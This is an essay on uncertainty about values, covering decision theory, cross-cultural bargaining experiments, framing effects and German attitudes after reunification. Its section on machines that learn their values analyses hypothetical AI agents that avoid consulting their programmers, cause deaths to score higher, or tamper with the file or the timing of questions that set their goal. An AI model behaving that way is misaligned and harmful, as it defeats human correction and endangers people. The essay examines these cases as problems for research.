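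|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plant pears | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Apples win by 5 to 3. If we double the pear scale, pears win by 6 to 5, even though each goal still ranks the two plantings as it did before and the robot has learned nothing about its goal or about gardening.

The problem remains even with a rule that treats all goals alike, such as one that scores the worst planting 0 and the best 1 under each goal. Apples and pears tie under that rule, but counting every goal equally is itself a judgement about how much each goal should count, and someone has to put that judgement into the robot.

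If the robot could read the file before planting, it wouldn't need a common scale. It would plant apples if it found one goal and pears if it found the other, and this would be best on any scale. The scale matters only when one act has to serve more than one possible goal.

Isaac Levi's answer was to leave the weights unspecified. On London and Mohseni's account, Levi would have an agent consider every way of weighting its conflicting values and rule out any act that isn't best under at least one of them. If apples get weight q and pears get 1 − q, planting apples scores 10q and planting pears scores 6(1 − q), so apples win when q is above 3/8 and pears win when it is below. Both plantings are therefore admissible, but leaving the field bare is not. The robot could then choose between them by some secondary value, such as which tree would be easier to dig up. Levi's method doesn't make the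 robot assume weights it doesn't know, but no single utility function can represent all the choices the method allows.

### Mr. Smith's bets

Economists have run into the same problem while trying to find out what people believe. Leonard Savage proved that if people's choices satisfy certain conditions, we can work out from them a unique probability for every event. One of his assumptions is that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever else happens. If its worth depends on the state, expected utility becomes

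Σ p(s) u(s,x),

and choices depend only on the products of p and u. Someone who could see only what the robot plants couldn't distinguish even odds with scores of 10 and 6 from odds of 5 to 3 with scores of 10 and 10. Both give apples and pears weights in the ratio 5 to 3.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through an example that Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

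Suppose Mr. Smith thinks the operation has an even chance of success. As a husband, he values money in proportion to the amount, but as a widower he would be more cautious and value it at the square root of the amount. The theorist offers him a choice between two bets. One pays 100 if the operation fails, and the other pays 100 if it succeeds in a particular way that he considers 10 percent likely. The first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think failure is the less likely of the two outcomes. If the prize is only 9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think failure is the more likely, even though his beliefs haven't changed.

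In another version, Mr. Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died, and money would then be a burden to him. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, so the theorist might conclude that he considers her death less likely than the impossible. Baccelli points out that neither husband is irrational. Savage's method of measurement requires the conditions they violate, but a sensible person has no reason to satisfy them.

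Baccelli argues that the only full solution is to use preferences that go beyond choices, including preferences about hypothetical situations. In the later *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only if the person can influence which state comes about. *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) adds that utility may depend on the act as well as the state, and concludes that the standard axioms give no satisfactory way to measure probabilities from behaviour.

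Mr. Smith presumably knows how much 100 would mean to him as a husband and as a widower, so we could ask him. We know the robot's odds but not the scale on which it values outcomes, and asking it wouldn't help unless its designer had built in an answer.

This is awkward for an internalist who says that W was Otto's real value all along and was in his brain. His brain may well determine W if he has a view about how much he would sacrifice for oaks or for herons, depending on what the file says. But if he has never had such a view, his brain contains t and no particular W, because many different functions fit him equally well. Those functions would have him do different things before he reads the file.

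### A machine that would rather not ask

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed machines that would learn what to value from their experience. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the idea as a rule for choosing an act a when the evidence so far is e:

maximise Σ P(w|e,a) Σ u(w) P(C(u)|w).

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, and the inner sum runs over possible utility functions u. C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The inner sum gives each world a fixed score, so this is W again, with the scale already chosen.

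Armstrong's example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns equal probability to two goals, one that scores a point for each cake and another that scores a point for each death, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. A badly designed machine would score its future acts by its present mixture of the two goals. If it asks, it expects either to bake a cake, worth 0.5, or to cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. It can score 1.5 by causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

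Armstrong's rule corrects this by using the goal that is correct in each world to score that world. Asking then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and not asking scores 1.5, so the machine asks.

But suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its odds stay even, and it can cause three deaths for an expected score of 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. The scale matters too. If a cake counted for 4 points instead of 1, asking would score 4 and not asking only 2, so the machine would ask, even though the answer would be the same.

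The fault is that the machine can affect which goal counts as correct. The expression t(E)(E) had the same fault, because Otto could have raised that score by editing his file. When a machine can affect the goal, even the constant c(E) matters. Adding 100 to every score under the pear goal wouldn't change which tree the robot should plant, but it would give the robot a strong reason to get someone to write "pears" in the file.

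Armstrong's remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". Nothing the machine does may change its average expectation of how likely each goal is to be correct:

E[P(C(u)|a)] = P(C(u)).

A machine that expects to hear "cake" must then already be sure that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. A machine can still learn, as long as it can't predict which way the answer will shift its beliefs.

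Armstrong found that this condition wasn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to be told that the harder thing is the right one. Being told this leaves the odds between cake and death even, so it satisfies the condition, but it lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the machine would still avoid being told. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the machine might learn. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build such a machine.

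The condition is easiest to meet if the goal depends on something already settled, such as what Otto originally typed. He can then learn his goal by reading the file, but reading it can't change the goal. If the goal is whatever the file will contain next week, or whatever the programmers will say when asked, the machine can affect what the goal is by tampering with the file or choosing when to ask.

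Armstrong also describes a machine that follows one goal until it receives a signal and then follows another. A correction to its score at the changeover cancels any gain or loss from switching, so the machine neither resists the signal nor tries to bring it about. This design needs no common scale, because the machine never weighs one goal against the other. But the machine never prepares for its next goal. For example, the night before its goal changed from apples to pears, a robot built this way would cut down every pear tree to get one extra apple.

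People often learn about their values by refining ones they already have. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and assume that whatever one gains, the other loses. After thinking or talking it over, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can do better by dividing it. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, agents benefit from stopping to refine their values before acting. They too assume that agents can't predict which way the refinement will go. But the arborist is clarifying a commitment she already endorses, whereas nothing in the robot favours apples over pears until it opens the file.

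### Deciding before the coin lands

All these agents revise their plans as they learn. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes another approach, which it credits to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for each observation it might make, and judges that policy by what it believed before it observed anything. This usually doesn't change what the agent does.

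It does make a difference in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* credits to Nesov. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn that the coin landed tails, so paying can no longer win you the $10,000. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss. At that point, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

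According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, the two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both imply that you should refuse to pay. People generally agree that you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the coin toss, and disagree only about what to do if you didn't commit.

The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same after heads as after tails. In the comments on *How I think about alignment*, the 2022 commenter asked what would happen without that assumption. The commenter considered a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people outside it correct its goals. Such an agent looks for its goal in its environment, so the goal depends on what it observes, and it may still be uncertain about the goal after observing. But an updateless agent has to pick the best policy before it observes anything. It can't yet know which goal the policy is supposed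 to serve, so it has no basis for ranking policies. The commenter concluded that "we need a different decision theory", even for an agent that isn't meant to be corrigible but has some of its goal's content in its environment.

Another forum comment describes what an updateless corrigible agent might do instead. As it learns, it could become any of several more specialised versions of itself, each with different knowledge and a different goal. The early agent would coordinate a coalition of these later selves, looking for a policy they could all accept, as game theorists do for people with conflicting interests. A later self could leave the coalition by no longer following the policy.

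For the gardening robot, the members of the coalition would be the apple-grower and the pear-grower it might become. This describes the robot's position in autumn well, but it doesn't tell the robot what to plant. It also doesn't explain why the apple-grower should honour a deal with a pear-grower that will never exist. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents using several versions of updateless theory would keep their properties over time, which is part of what a lasting coalition would need.

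### Lollipops and paperclips

In a 2024 forum discussion of the same difficulty, one participant described a version of updateless decision theory in which an agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, finds the policy that looked best from there, and applies it to what it knows now. The participant found it suspicious that the earlier self, which might not know who or where it was, was supposed to use the later self's utility function.

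The participant first considered letting the policy, P, take the later utility function as an input. But the earlier self would then have to add up the utilities of many possible later selves, and there is no standard way to do that. The next proposal was for the earlier self to also choose a rule, V, that would turn whatever the agent came to know into a utility function on a scale that allowed comparisons. It would choose P and V together so that P scored as highly as possible by V.

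The participant soon withdrew this proposal. An agent free to choose its own V can choose one that gives everything a million points. In the corrected version, the earlier self also has its own preferences, including some about how its values should develop, and it chooses P and V to satisfy them. This works better, but only because the earlier self now has a utility function before it learns anything, as standard theory requires.

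A critic in the same discussion argued that once someone has specified V, updateless theory needs no change, because the agent can treat V's output as one more observation, like a number in the corner of its vision. The participant replied that the agent doesn't receive such an observation automatically, so it needs V to get from experience to utilities. The critic agreed, but thought this picture suited only rigid values, because people build up their values gradually, along with their concepts and plans, and putting that whole process into V hides it.

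The critic also worried that unlikely goals would dominate such an agent's behavior if they were easy to satisfy. Suppose the robot thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its goal is to collect pebbles, worth one point each, and a nearby beach has a million of them. Collecting pebbles then has an expected score of 1,000, so the robot abandons the orchard.

The participant replied with a story in which being exploited by one's other possible selves looks more reasonable. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, while in world P it is the other way round. A paperclip-maximiser finds itself in L, where a lollipop-maximiser asks it to hand over all its resources. The lollipop-maximiser says it had committed itself to doing the same if they turned out to be in P, provided the paperclip-maximiser would do so in L.

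An updateless agent would accept the bargain because it does better on average. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and each agent has enough resources to make ten of the easy product or one of the hard one. Without the bargain, the paperclip-maximiser makes one paperclip in L and ten in P, an average of 5.5. With it, there are no paperclips in L and twenty in P, an average of 10. The lollipop-maximiser gains just as much by its own count, so nobody has to decide how many lollipops a paperclip is worth. The participant still thought it would be absurd to accept every bargain of this kind, for example one that a pain-maximiser proposed because pain happened to be easy to produce.

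### Bargaining instead of measuring

The essay *Geometric UDT* builds a decision procedure on gains from trade of this kind. It belongs to an approach that, according to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, lets an agent revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it observes. The agent divides its uncertainty into hypotheses, some of which can be about what it should value. For each hypothesis, it calculates how much a policy would gain compared with simply updating as it goes along. It then chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains.

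Multiplying the gains removes the problem with units. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the robot can divide its field and that its fallback is to leave the field bare. If it plants a share f with apples and the rest with pears, the product is

10f × 6(1 − f) = 60f(1 − f),

which is largest when f is one half. If we double the pear scale, the 60 becomes 120, and one half is still best.

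But the result now depends heavily on the fallback. If the robot's fallback gave a third of the field to apples and left the rest bare, the best share for apples would be two thirds. And if the robot can't divide the field, either planting gives one of the goals no gain, so both products are zero and the method ranks them equally. The essay's author concedes this in the comments and says the method could probably be improved.

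The author also says there that we can turn uncertainty about values into uncertainty about the right starting probabilities by treating the correct values as one of the facts about the world. The author adds that in updateless theory, probabilities feel more like a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about each possible world. This is what we should expect from Mr. Smith's bets. An agent might give more weight to worlds where its goal is apples because it considers those worlds more likely or because it cares about them more, and it would choose the same policy either way.

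The commenter was therefore right that an updateless agent can't rank its policies by a goal it hasn't read, but this doesn't show that we need a different decision theory. The agent can rank them by W, using ordinary mathematics. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximises a reward it receives from outside. The paper generalises AIXI to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy still exists. Since an agent's history includes whatever it has read about its goal, a suitable W could be one of these utility functions.

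No theorem of this kind determines how much the robot should value an apple tree compared with a pear tree. An agent that reads its goal before it acts doesn't need this comparison. An updateless agent needs it more often, because it may have to make sacrifices for a goal that it will turn out not to have. If the robot's designer has given it a scale for comparing the trees, or a fallback, everything that guides its autumn planting is inside the machine, and only the choice between apples and pears is in the file. If the designer hasn't, we could work out from a perfect scan of the robot and a copy of the file what it should have planted, but not what it would have been reasonable to plant in autumn.

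## Bargaining games in small-scale societies

Otto, the novice and the gardening robot are invented examples. Economists and anthropologists have studied how much real people's choices vary with their surroundings by giving money to people in very different societies and recording how they share it. They mainly use the ultimatum game, which two people play once without learning each other's identity.

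Suppose an experimenter provides ten coins. One player, the proposer, offers some of them to the other, the responder. If the proposer offers three and the responder accepts, the responder gets three and the proposer keeps seven. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even one coin. A proposer who cared only about money, and knew that the responder did too, would therefore offer just one.

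Almost nobody plays like this. University students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time. Because of those refusals, a generous offer can earn the proposer more. A proposer who offers two of the ten coins has an even chance of keeping eight, for an average of four, while an equal split that the responder is sure to accept leaves the proposer with five. So a generous offer may come from a concern for fairness or from a fear of getting nothing.

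### Fifteen societies

Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had played the game in much the same way. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and their offers were far lower. To find out whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a longer analysis, with 564 pairs of players. The stakes were worth at least a day's local wages.

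Mean offers ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga to 58 percent in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. Henrich also used the Machiguenga instructions with graduate students he knew in Los Angeles, who offered 48 percent on average, so the wording can't explain the low offers in Peru. Henrich and colleagues give these figures for six of the groups:

| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused | Sharing in daily life |
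|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little outside the family |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat, often unwillingly |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | Little outside the family |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | Gifts put the receiver in debt |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | Households pay towards roads and schools |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their catch to the camp |

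Responders varied as much as proposers did. More than three quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30 percent, yet only one responder refused. The Hadza refused 43 percent of offers of a fifth or less. The Gnau and the Au, another people of Papua New Guinea, refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half.

The average offer was higher than the offer that would have earned a proposer the most, in every group where the team could estimate the latter. Risk aversion is an unlikely reason. For it to explain the offers of the Shona of Zimbabwe, who were not the most extreme case, they would have had to value four cents for certain as much as a 50% chance of nine dollars. But pessimism about which offers would be refused would explain the offers quite well. In several groups, proposers gave slightly more than the largest amount that anyone seemed likely to refuse.

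An ultimatum offer is therefore weak evidence of what a proposer cares about for its own sake. The dictator game is better evidence, because the second player cannot refuse. The Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane also played this game, and gave 31, 20 and 32 percent on average. They gave less than in the ultimatum game, but few or none of them gave nothing, the most common choice among students.

### Markets and whaling crews

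The team suspected that people share more with strangers if their livelihood depends on cooperating outside the family, or if they often buy and sell. To rank the societies on each factor, the field researchers stood in a line. Each compared the society they had studied with those studied by the researchers on either side, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. The Machiguenga ranked near the bottom for cooperation because each family supports itself. Lamalera ranked highest because a whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or more.

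In the 2001 analysis, the two rankings accounted for 68 percent of the variance, or spread, in the groups' mean offers. The 2005 analysis used a broader index of market integration, which included settlement size and political complexity, and accounted for 47 percent. Both figures are large for such crude measures. But the researchers made the rankings by judgement, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which way the causation runs. Trade may make people fairer to strangers, or people who are fair to strangers may find it easier to trade.

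*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) replaced the line of researchers with a measurement of the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in a Missouri town. The study covered 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the project, and the stake was one day's wage. Mean offers ranged from 25 to 51 percent in the ultimatum game and from 26 to 47 percent in the dictator game.

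Market integration alone accounted for 52 percent of the variance in the populations' mean dictator offers. Members of communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the stake, depending on the game. Followers of Christianity or Islam also offered more, but this result disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between continents. Larger communities were more willing to punish low offers.

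The dictator result matters most here because the other player can't refuse the offer, so fear of refusal can't explain why people give money away. It suggests that people in market societies have come to care more about treating strangers fairly, or at least about following a rule that requires it.

### Neighbours who play differently

The percentages for group averages don't show how much individuals differed. In the 2005 analysis, a person's group accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. If the two rankings capture about half of that, they account for roughly 6 percent of the variation among individuals. Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth didn't predict offers across the groups. In 2010, a statistical model with market integration, religion and seven other variables accounted for 10 to 14 percent of the variance in individual offers in each game.

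Some of the most useful comparisons involve people who live side by side. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, Ecuador, often intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar still offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua only 25. Each group had only about fifteen proposers, so the exact figures are imprecise. But because the proposers' immediate surroundings were so similar, the difference must come mainly from something they brought with them, such as their upbringing or what they expected of other people. An internalist would expect this, though an externalist could say that each group's own standard of fairness still applied to its members.

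Other comparisons suggest that people adapt to their current circumstances. Hadza camps break up and re-form, and people move freely between them, yet players in the largest camp offered 40 percent and those in the smaller camps 27 percent. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, people may switch between herding and farming several times in a life. Farmers refused five of twenty offers and herders one of twenty. Perhaps moving to a bigger camp or starting to farm changes how people play, or perhaps people who already play differently are the ones who choose to do it.

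### A game that looks like a harambee

The team also had the Orma play a public goods game. Each of four players received some money and could put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four, regardless of who had contributed. A player got back only half of each coin he put in, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. But the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything.

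Orma players in Kenya immediately likened the public goods game to a harambee, a collection to which local households contribute when their community wants a school or a road. They named it "the harambee game". On average they contributed 58 percent of their money, and a quarter of them contributed all of it.

In a real harambee, people expect richer households to give more. Richer Orma players also gave more in the public goods game, but not in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not associate with a harambee. If wealth itself made people generous, richer players should have given more in both games. With only 24 players, this isn't conclusive, but it's the best evidence in the project that people were applying a rule from a particular institution.

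The refusals in Papua New Guinea have a similar explanation. Among the Au and Gnau, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, owes a debt that the giver may collect when and how they choose, so people often turn down large gifts. A responder who refused 60 percent of the stake may have felt uneasy about accepting for the same reason, even though an anonymous stranger could never have collected the debt.

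Lamalera whalers divide each catch into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. Their stake in the game was worth ten days' wages, and most split it equally. Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and share, while some Hadza hunters wait until dark to sneak meat home.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players asked themselves what familiar situation the new game resembled, then did what that situation called for. This is plausible, but the researchers made most of these matches after seeing the results, and an anthropologist who knows a society well can probably find something in it that resembles almost any pattern of offers. The Orma thought of the harambee themselves, but in two other places the experimenter had suggested a resemblance. The researcher among the Aché explained the ultimatum game by comparing it to the way they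 share the fat of a carcass, and the one in Conambo invited players to a *minga*, the local word for a communal work party.

The two possible explanations, a general disposition and a rule for a particular situation, could both be true. Across the six societies that played both games, groups that gave more in one tended to give more in the other, with a correlation of 0.79, which favours a general disposition. The behaviour of the wealthier Orma players is evidence for a rule specific to the situation.

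### Changing only the name

Nearly everything differs between a group of players in Peru and one in Kenya, whereas in a framing experiment people from one population play the same game for the same money, and only the description varies. The best-known example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross told some players that it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game. According to a survey of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), there were 48 players, and those told it was the Community Game cooperated about 35 percentage points more often.

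Later results are mixed. An experiment with 448 players found a gap of 18.5 points in the same direction, but several others found no clear effect, and a few found slightly less cooperation under the friendlier name. *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024) also found lower contributions in one version of a Community Game, mainly because first movers gave less and the others followed them.

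Naming a local institution can also lead players to give less, even when the institution is based on generosity. Among the Maasai of Kenya, *osotua* is a lasting relationship in which people give to one another according to need. The anthropologist Lee Cronk had Maasai players play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* (Lightner, Barclay and Hagen, 2017) recounts that some players were also told "This is an osotua game." They transferred 28 percent on average, compared with 35 percent among those who weren't told this, perhaps because osotua is about need and nobody in the game was in need.

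In a pilot study with 374 people, Lightner and colleagues presented the ultimatum game to some players as a currency exchange, with one player as the banker and the other as the customer. In the ordinary game, the mean offer was 43.5 percent. Proposers who played the customer offered 18 percent, as a bank fee, while proposers who played the banker offered 69 percent and kept the rest as their fee. That gap is wider than the one between the Machiguenga and the Lamalera, even though everyone in the study came from the same online pool.

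None of this shows that a name can change what a person values. A player who splits a windfall equally and charges a customer a small fee could value fair dealing in both cases. The player judges from the story what is fair, as the builder judges from custom how much notice is reasonable.

### Preferences that depend on other people

A name might also affect what players expect of one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that following a social norm usually involves a conditional preference: a person prefers to follow the rule if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should, and would perhaps punish them if they didn't. Without those beliefs, the same person may prefer to break it. An Orma household might gladly pay into a harambee when the neighbours are paying, but feel foolish as the only contributor.

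If Bicchieri is right, it is easy to mistake a change in beliefs for a change in values. Suppose Amina always wants to match the average contribution she expects from the others. If her expectation drops from 12 coins to 5, she will give 5 instead of 12. An observer who saw only the contributions might conclude that she had become less generous, but she still wants to match the others.

Experimenters can measure a conditional preference directly by asking people what they would do in each possible case. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* describes a public goods game with 188 players in Zurich, which was called the Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or just Game. Each player had 20 points and stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. Under every name, between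 60 and 77 percent of players were conditional cooperators like Amina, and the mix of types didn't differ reliably between names. Over ten rounds with changing partners, though, contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, and players' expectations of one another also differed.

Two further tests in the same survey suggest that a game's name works mainly by changing what players believe others will do. In the experiment with 448 players, the effect vanished when one player moved first and the other saw the move before replying, which left less to guess. In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) tried different names for the dictator game, where such beliefs hardly matter, and the names made little difference. But beliefs may not explain the whole effect. In Zurich, the name made the most difference to people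 who had earlier scored as generous. They kept contributing in the Community Game, while similar people in the Wall Street Game stopped.

Bicchieri's conditions are about what a person *believes* others do and expect. If all Amina's neighbours secretly decided last night to stop contributing, she would still put in her 12 coins this morning. Her conditional preference and her belief about the neighbours are both in her brain, so an internalist can accept everything Bicchieri says. This would be an externalist example only if Amina wanted what her neighbours really count as a fair share, so that she could be wrong about what she wanted and not just about them.

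### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people may not have a preference until someone asks for it, so the players may not have arrived with preferences, as it has seemed so far. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like the following one, which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used in 1979.

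| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | 1 in 36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win $16 | 25 in 36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

When people have to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, many choose the safe bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 73 percent of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

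Grether and Plott suspected that psychologists had produced the effect by using careless methods or not paying people properly. They tried to eliminate it but failed. When the bets were for real money, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when no money was at stake. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, happened only 13 percent of the time with real money.

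The usual explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win, $16 or $4, and adjust it too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. If so, they may have had no stored ranking of the two bets. People construct a preference when they need one, and how they construct it depends on the question.

This is a third possibility, besides the value being in the brain or in culture. A brain scan might not reveal a complete set of preferences, because there may be gaps. Otto's brain had a similar gap if he had never considered how many oaks were worth a heron. But an incomplete set of preferences can still depend on the brain alone. An internalist can say that the brain determines how a person would answer each question, and that where the answers conflict, the person has no settled preference.

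These results also don't extend to every preference. The bets are worth almost the same, and nobody cares about a bet for its own sake. Maya would refuse to exchange her father for a more cheerful man however the question was worded. People seem most likely to construct preferences when the options are unfamiliar or nearly equal, and a Machiguenga farmer's first ultimatum game was unfamiliar. If he decided what to offer by thinking of something he already knew, he constructed a preference on the spot but drew on his own culture to do it.

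### Most disagreement is among compatriots

Large surveys also suggest that societies differ less than the extreme cases imply. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) measured patience, altruism, trust and three other traits in about 80,000 people in 76 countries. For each trait, differences between countries accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance, and the rest came from differences between people in the same country. That is close to the 12 percent found in the small-scale societies.

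Surveys of values support the same conclusion. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz, 2011) compared three large international datasets and found that most values varied much more among people within a country than between countries, with conformity the main exception. But *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022 and found that national averages had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression.

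These figures are evidence against the idea that a country's culture gives everyone in it the same values. They don't measure how much culture matters overall, because a country contains many cultures. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was the village they came from, and a survey that compared only Bolivia with Peru would have counted the differences between villages as disagreement within a country. Families, churches and trades differ as well. Genes presumably explain some of the remaining variation, as twin studies suggest, and some of it is noise in people's answers.

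A larger share of the variance between countries would not help the externalist either. Even if nationality accounted for 90 percent of the variance in some value, people could still have completely absorbed that value by the age of twenty. Henrich and colleagues hold a similar view, that "human preferences are programmable and are often internalized". They mean that children learn a rule, such as treating strangers equally, and come to value it for itself.

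### Why no set of offers could settle it

The field studies are good evidence against economists who treat preferences as given, because they show that preferences vary with ways of life in a pattern that is unlikely to be chance. But they compare people whose brains and surroundings both differ, so they can't show whether internalists or externalists are right. Studies of migrants and of Germans after reunification, whose surroundings changed while their pasts stayed the same, can separate the effects of upbringing and present circumstances somewhat better.

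Framing experiments come closer to holding the brain fixed. If the experimenter assigns the game's name at random, the two groups' brains should be alike on average until participants read the instructions. One group then reads "Community" and the other reads "Wall Street", so their brains differ before anyone makes a choice.

An experiment that records only choices can't show whether part of what players want depends on their communities, however well it is designed. Two players with identical brains and identical instructions will make the same choices, whatever their communities count as fair, just as Oscar and Twin Oscar do the same thing with their two glasses.

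An interview might provide evidence that the game data can't. Suppose an Orma player gives half his money because he thinks that is the proper share for a household like his in a harambee, and an elder later tells him the proper share is two thirds. He might say that he gave what he wanted to and would give more next time if people expected it. Or he might say that he meant to give his proper share and fell short. The second answer would be some evidence for the externalist, though he gave half in either case.

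## Germans after reunification, and migrants

In October 1990, West Germany's political and economic system replaced the one East Germans had known since the 1940s, but their memories and convictions did not change overnight. Migrants also enter new surroundings with the same brains. What happens to both groups' attitudes afterwards can help to show whether values are held only in the brain or partly in culture and environment.

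Suppose Petra and Jens grew up in Leipzig, and in 1989 both would have said that the state should look after the old. Petra has stored this value and would keep it anywhere. Jens's surroundings sustain his: he holds it only while his newspaper and workmates keep repeating it, and would drop it within a year or two of moving away. Their answers would have been the same in 1989 but should have clearly differed by the late 1990s.

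This distinction differs from the one between internalism and externalism. A pill can keep a man's blood pressure down, but the pressure is still in his arteries. Similarly, Jens's brain state may fully determine what he values on any given day, even if that state would soon change without the newspaper.

### East and West Germans on what the state should do

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a panel survey that returns to the same German households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. The answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" counted as support for state provision. Each question had about 18,500 answers. The paper classed people as East German if they had lived in the East before reunification, even if they had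 since moved.

In 1997, 56 percent of East Germans and 38 percent of West Germans thought the state should provide for the old. The gaps on the other questions were about as wide. Among people of the same age, income, schooling, occupation and family situation, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour state provision.

The gap was much larger among older people. Among people born after 1975, who were children or young teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell, East Germans were only 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state. Among those born before 1931, the difference was between 21 and 49 points. Older people in the West tended to want less from the state than younger ones did, and in the East they tended to want more.

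Support for state pensions may reflect a belief about what works rather than something people care about for its own sake. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, which is a good reason to want the state to help. But the gap in support hardly shrank when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for this belief. Other beliefs, such as whether private insurers can be trusted, might explain more of it.

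### How long until the gap closes?

By 2002 East and West Germans had moved closer together on every question. To work out how long full agreement would take, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a probit model, which multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of favouring state provision. Let b be the coefficient for being East German in 1997, and c the amount by which it fell in the five years to 2002. If it kept falling at that rate, the gap would close 5b/c years after 1997. For the unemployed, that is

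5 × 0.432 / 0.123 = 17.6 years.

| Financial security for | b | c | Years from 1997 until the gap closes | Share of the gap left in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | 0.432 | 0.123 | 17.6 | 24% |
| The sick | 0.434 | 0.161 | 13.5 | 55% |
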